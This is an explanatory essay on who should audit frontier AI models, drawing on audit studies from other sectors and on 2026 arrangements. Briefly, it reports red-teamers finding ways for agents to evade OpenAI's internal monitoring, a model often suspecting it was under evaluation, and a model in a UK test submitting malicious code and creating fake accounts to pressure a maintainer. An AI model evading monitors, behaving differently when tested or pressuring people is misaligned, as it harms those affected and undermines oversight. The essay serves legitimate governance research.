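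The inspection experiment changed how many visits took place and how the regulator chose them, but not who made them, so it doesn't show that private auditors are better than public inspectors. Still, it is a reason for caution about the staffing estimates for AI. A government that hired 200 auditors might get very little for its money if they spent their time on models that were unlikely to be dangerous.

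The two experiments also suggest a division of labour between the regulator and private auditors. Even with good targeting, the regulator lacked good information about how much each plant polluted, which honest private audits could supply. The private auditors depended on the regulator because plants had a reason to clean up only if a bad report could lead to a penalty.

None of these studies compares public employees with private auditors appointed by a public body, so the choice between them has to depend on other considerations, such as legal powers and access to classified information. Public employment does not guarantee independence; FAA managers, for example, overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

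### Whether it is enough to inspect the auditors

Another option is to let companies keep choosing their auditors and have a regulator inspect the auditors' work. American accounting has worked this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some foreign governments do not allow inspections in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and they reported a larger number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed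 fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, and the benefit appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in those without one.

The countries that refuse inspections may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. One of the measures is also doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures with the faults that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Audits that ended in a warning about the client's survival had more faults, not fewer, perhaps because some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer.

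The measure based on financial controls is better supported. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of internal controls, auditors later issued more adverse opinions to clients that deserved them. Audit fees also rose.

Public oversight can therefore improve the work of auditors whom companies choose and pay, which supports leaving less critical AI audits to a supervised private market. But Lamoreaux compared auditors with and without inspection and included no independently appointed auditors, so it doesn't follow that oversight removes the conflict of interest.

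Gujarat's old rules also show how little formal oversight can achieve. Auditors made up readings despite certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion, and nobody regularly went back to repeat the measurements.

### From factory chimneys to AI models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, although they believe the same conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside auditors. It probably exists in AI too, where developers often choose who tests their models. It is less clear whether the Gujarat remedy would work as well in AI.

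Repeat measurements were useful in Gujarat because two competent laboratories following the same procedure should get similar results from the same wastewater. AI benchmarks are the closest equivalent, since a second auditor can rerun the questions cheaply. But according to the three-step logic, benchmarks are the audits that least need independence. Adversarial tests had no standard procedure when Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024. If one team of biologists finds that a model gives dangerous help and another does not, the second team may have been lenient, less skilled or less lucky. A regulator could investigate the disagreement but could not fairly base the second team's pay on it.

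Rating agencies were more lenient on complex deals, which suggests that leniency is a bigger danger where outsiders struggle to check the work. So for the most critical AI tests, the case against letting developers choose their auditors is, if anything, stronger than in Gujarat. However, one of the main tools for keeping an appointed auditor honest is weaker.

The number of qualified auditors matters too. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active and more volunteered for the new scheme than it needed. Random assignment did little harm, because any certified team could take the samples. But few people can test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, so a random draw would often pick an auditor with the wrong skills. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise, but then the appointing body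 has to know enough to judge that expertise. Threatening to exclude an auditor would also be hard if only two or three others could replace it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. This would suit AI, but it would also give the auditor and client longer to become close.

A company-chosen auditor is also in a weaker position in AI than in Gujarat, where an audit firm that lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. An AI auditor that lost one developer would lose a large part of its market, much as a rating agency would if it lost a major bank.

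The biggest difference may be in why audits fail. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but often chose not to, so better incentives could correct much of the problem. Changing who pays the auditor would not help when an honest AI auditor misses a dangerous ability, either because nobody yet knows how to draw it out or because the developer gave too little access to the model.

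## How advanced AI is audited in 2026

Developers still do most of the testing of advanced AI themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations did much of the rest, and some of them receive funding from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

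Outside auditing grew quickly in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and GPT, let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, a safety lab that looks for deceptive behaviour. Six companies also promised the White House they would hire external auditors. Among public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), test models directly, and the European Union's AI Office can also do so.

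| Auditor | Chosen by | Scope | Access | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The developer | Continuing work inside the company | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | The developer | Agreed with each evaluator | Embedded, within that scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
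| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Whether internal controls work | Left open | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public body | Models | Voluntary, including unreleased models | Publishes findings |
| CAISSI | Public body | Models | Voluntary, including unreleased models | Has stopped publishing |
| EU AI Office | Public body, or experts it appoints | Models | Can demand it, including source code | Subject to confidentiality rules |

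Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in the most critical model tests. The British and European arrangements are fairly close to this, but the American ones mostly are not, and most of the leading developers are American.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI described its agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

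METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't choose someone else, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. This makes METR an auditee-selected auditor in Stein and colleagues' terms. The first step of their logic excludes such auditors from critical audits, yet METR now has some of the deepest access any outsider has had to an AI developer.

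Some evidence suggests that evaluators in this position can be tough. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported on three weeks of tests by two researchers, one of its own and one from Redwood Research, who had deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

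Efing and Hau found that credit ratings were lenient towards large customers, a pattern visible only across hundreds of deals, so one critical report doesn't rule out similar leniency in AI evaluations. An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer for access, and has little to study without it. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company followed the redaction rules, because they can't tell whether a redaction was narrow without seeing what the company removed.

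### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
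- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees will also "aim" to meet by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

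An audit of whether a company's controls work is largely a governance audit, which Stein and colleagues would leave to private auditors under public oversight. But under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the minimum standards are internal and may not exist until a month after the auditor starts. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

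The scope could also turn out to be more critical than it looks. A company might have a control meant to detect whether a new model can help design a pathogen. An auditor can check on paper that the control exists and that someone is responsible for it. To find out whether it works, the auditor has to test the model for the same ability and see whether the company missed anything. Stein and colleagues would reserve that test for a public or publicly appointed auditor.

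Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies already take some of the promised steps. Since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI might meet the December deadline with the evaluators they already have. The accord could matter more for companies that don't have evaluators, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

### Audits required by law

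Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. It is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable models, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But making audits compulsory doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, and auditors made up readings when the plants hired them.

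The EU has given the strongest powers to a public body, the AI Office. From August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Stein and colleagues recommend almost exactly this arrangement for critical audits. But the Office can use these powers only in certain cases, such as when a developer's documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Its evaluations are therefore closer to investigations than to routine audits of every new model.

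For routine tests, the EU relies more on its voluntary code of practice for developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. They also report that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

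Federal audit rules in the United States remain proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft, contains a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence under that bill. This would remove a safeguard that Stein and colleagues and Hadfield and Clark all rely on. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

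### Public testers in London and Washington

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to the public auditor that Stein and colleagues have in mind. It designs and runs its own evaluations, as *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains, so a public body develops the tests, collects the evidence and judges the results. Developers give it access voluntarily, because Britain has no dedicated AI law to compel them.

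The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result gives the auditor less information. Verification then becomes more expensive, which makes the audit more critical on Stein and colleagues' scale.

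A public auditor can also create risks, even when it is independent of the developer. In a July 2026 test by the institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards turned off, an earlier model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

CAISSI also depends on voluntary access. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. Participation is voluntary, and the White House does not plan to publish the review framework, according to a separate Fortune (2026) report.

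CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That puts the UK budget at around $80 million. If each auditor cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, and both bodies spent their whole budgets on auditors, CAISSI could employ 40 and the UK institute 320. The $250,000 is a rough assumption, and both bodies also pay for computing and other work, so the real numbers should be lower.

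Stein and colleagues thought that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public auditors. The UK institute has roughly enough money to hire that many. CAISSI does not, although it is the public tester in the country with most of the leading developers. A staff of forty would be just below 43 full-time staff, the low end of the task-based estimate for six developers.

### Independent of companies, but not of politicians

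CAISSI also casts doubt on the assumption that a public body is the independent option. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress had started asking why. It had no permanent leader. The director hired in April lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months.

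An earlier story, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither shows that anyone changed a test result. Some people quoted by ABC News argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry.

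Stein and colleagues name politicisation as an exception to the independence of public bodies. Their ranking mainly concerns independence from the audited company, which CAISI still has in the sense that no developer selects or pays it. But a developer may be able to influence the politicians who oversee CAISI. An administration that wants its AI industry to win a race with China could also prefer favourable audit results even if no developer lobbies for them.

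The exception weakens the three-step logic because it also affects the obvious fallback. If the public body is politicised, a publicly appointed auditor could do the critical audit instead, but the same government would appoint that auditor. Both types of auditor that the logic accepts for critical tests therefore fail together. A government could reduce the risk by having an arm's-length body make the appointments, with fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish. Institutes in other countries could also repeat some of the tests if developers gave them access.

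Withholding some findings is justified, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. But that danger doesn't explain why an institute would stop publishing altogether. For now, the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI chose appear freer to publish than the American public body.

### A private alternative with four levels of assurance

The main alternative to the public-auditor model is the system of private auditors that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). These auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, would have deep and secure access to confidential information. The proposal aims to avoid both letting companies check their own work and relying completely on governments to have enough expertise, capacity and agility. CAISI's year is a good example of the risk of relying on governments. The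 long author list includes Robert Trager, who also worked on the paper by Stein and colleagues, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could gain from more private auditing.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits by how much confidence they can provide. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and access | Independence rules | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
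| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box, with some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months; gray-box, internal records and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, diversified revenue, disclosed terms | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
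| 3: High | Several years; white-box, with authority to examine anything | Payment from a source other than the company | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; full access, with unannounced inspections | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

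They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. They described level 1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January, but METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond it.

An audit covers the whole company, because an auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about the developer. For example, the company may use a riskier model internally, or its public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. They want a lead auditor to combine evidence on the models, the computing hardware and the company's governance, and to bring in specialists where needed.

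This is a fair criticism of the three-step logic, which assigns each audit separately. If a public body tests the model, one private firm checks security and another reads the governance files, all three might pass a company whose weakness shows only when their findings are combined. Stein and colleagues could answer that a public body should combine them, but the staffing estimate would then have to include that work.

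Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3 and above.

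Stein and colleagues would object to this at levels 1 and 2. A level 1 audit can include private tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, under the lightest independence rules of the four levels. In the three-step logic, grave potential harm favours a stricter choice of auditor, however short the engagement is. Brundage and colleagues instead tie independence to the confidence the audit is meant to provide, so an auditor whom the developer selected and paid can run a test for a catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues would probably reply that level 1 is only a start, and that a limited outside test is better than none while the stricter levels are infeasible.

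Changing who pays was only part of the remedy that worked in Gujarat, where the researchers also assigned the auditors. If a developer can still choose among auditors paid from a common fund, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please the developer.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues adds most on secrecy. Stein and colleagues treat security clearance as a limit on what private auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues describe ways around part of that limit, such as work on the company's premises, monitored devices, and secure environments where auditors can test the model without taking it away. These environments should also stop the developer from seeing the tests, so it can't train a model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Companies and auditors could publish redacted reports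 and give the full versions to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

The two proposals overlap more than their titles suggest. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting regulator. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke accreditation. They expect level 4 to require government for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should run the dangerous-capability tests that are possible today.

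### What happens after an auditor finds a problem

All of these designs aim to produce a good audit, but an audit is of little use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

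Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

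The 86% figure probably overstates the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as giving no response. Some companies may also avoid describing a repair because the description would help attackers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large the overstatement is, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to give outsiders confidence.

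The three-step logic ends with the choice of auditor, so it offers little guidance on what should happen after an audit. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on sectors such as food, drugs and transport. The White House accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for follow-up. If the auditors' reports stay with that committee, outsiders will not be able to count the findings or the responses to them.
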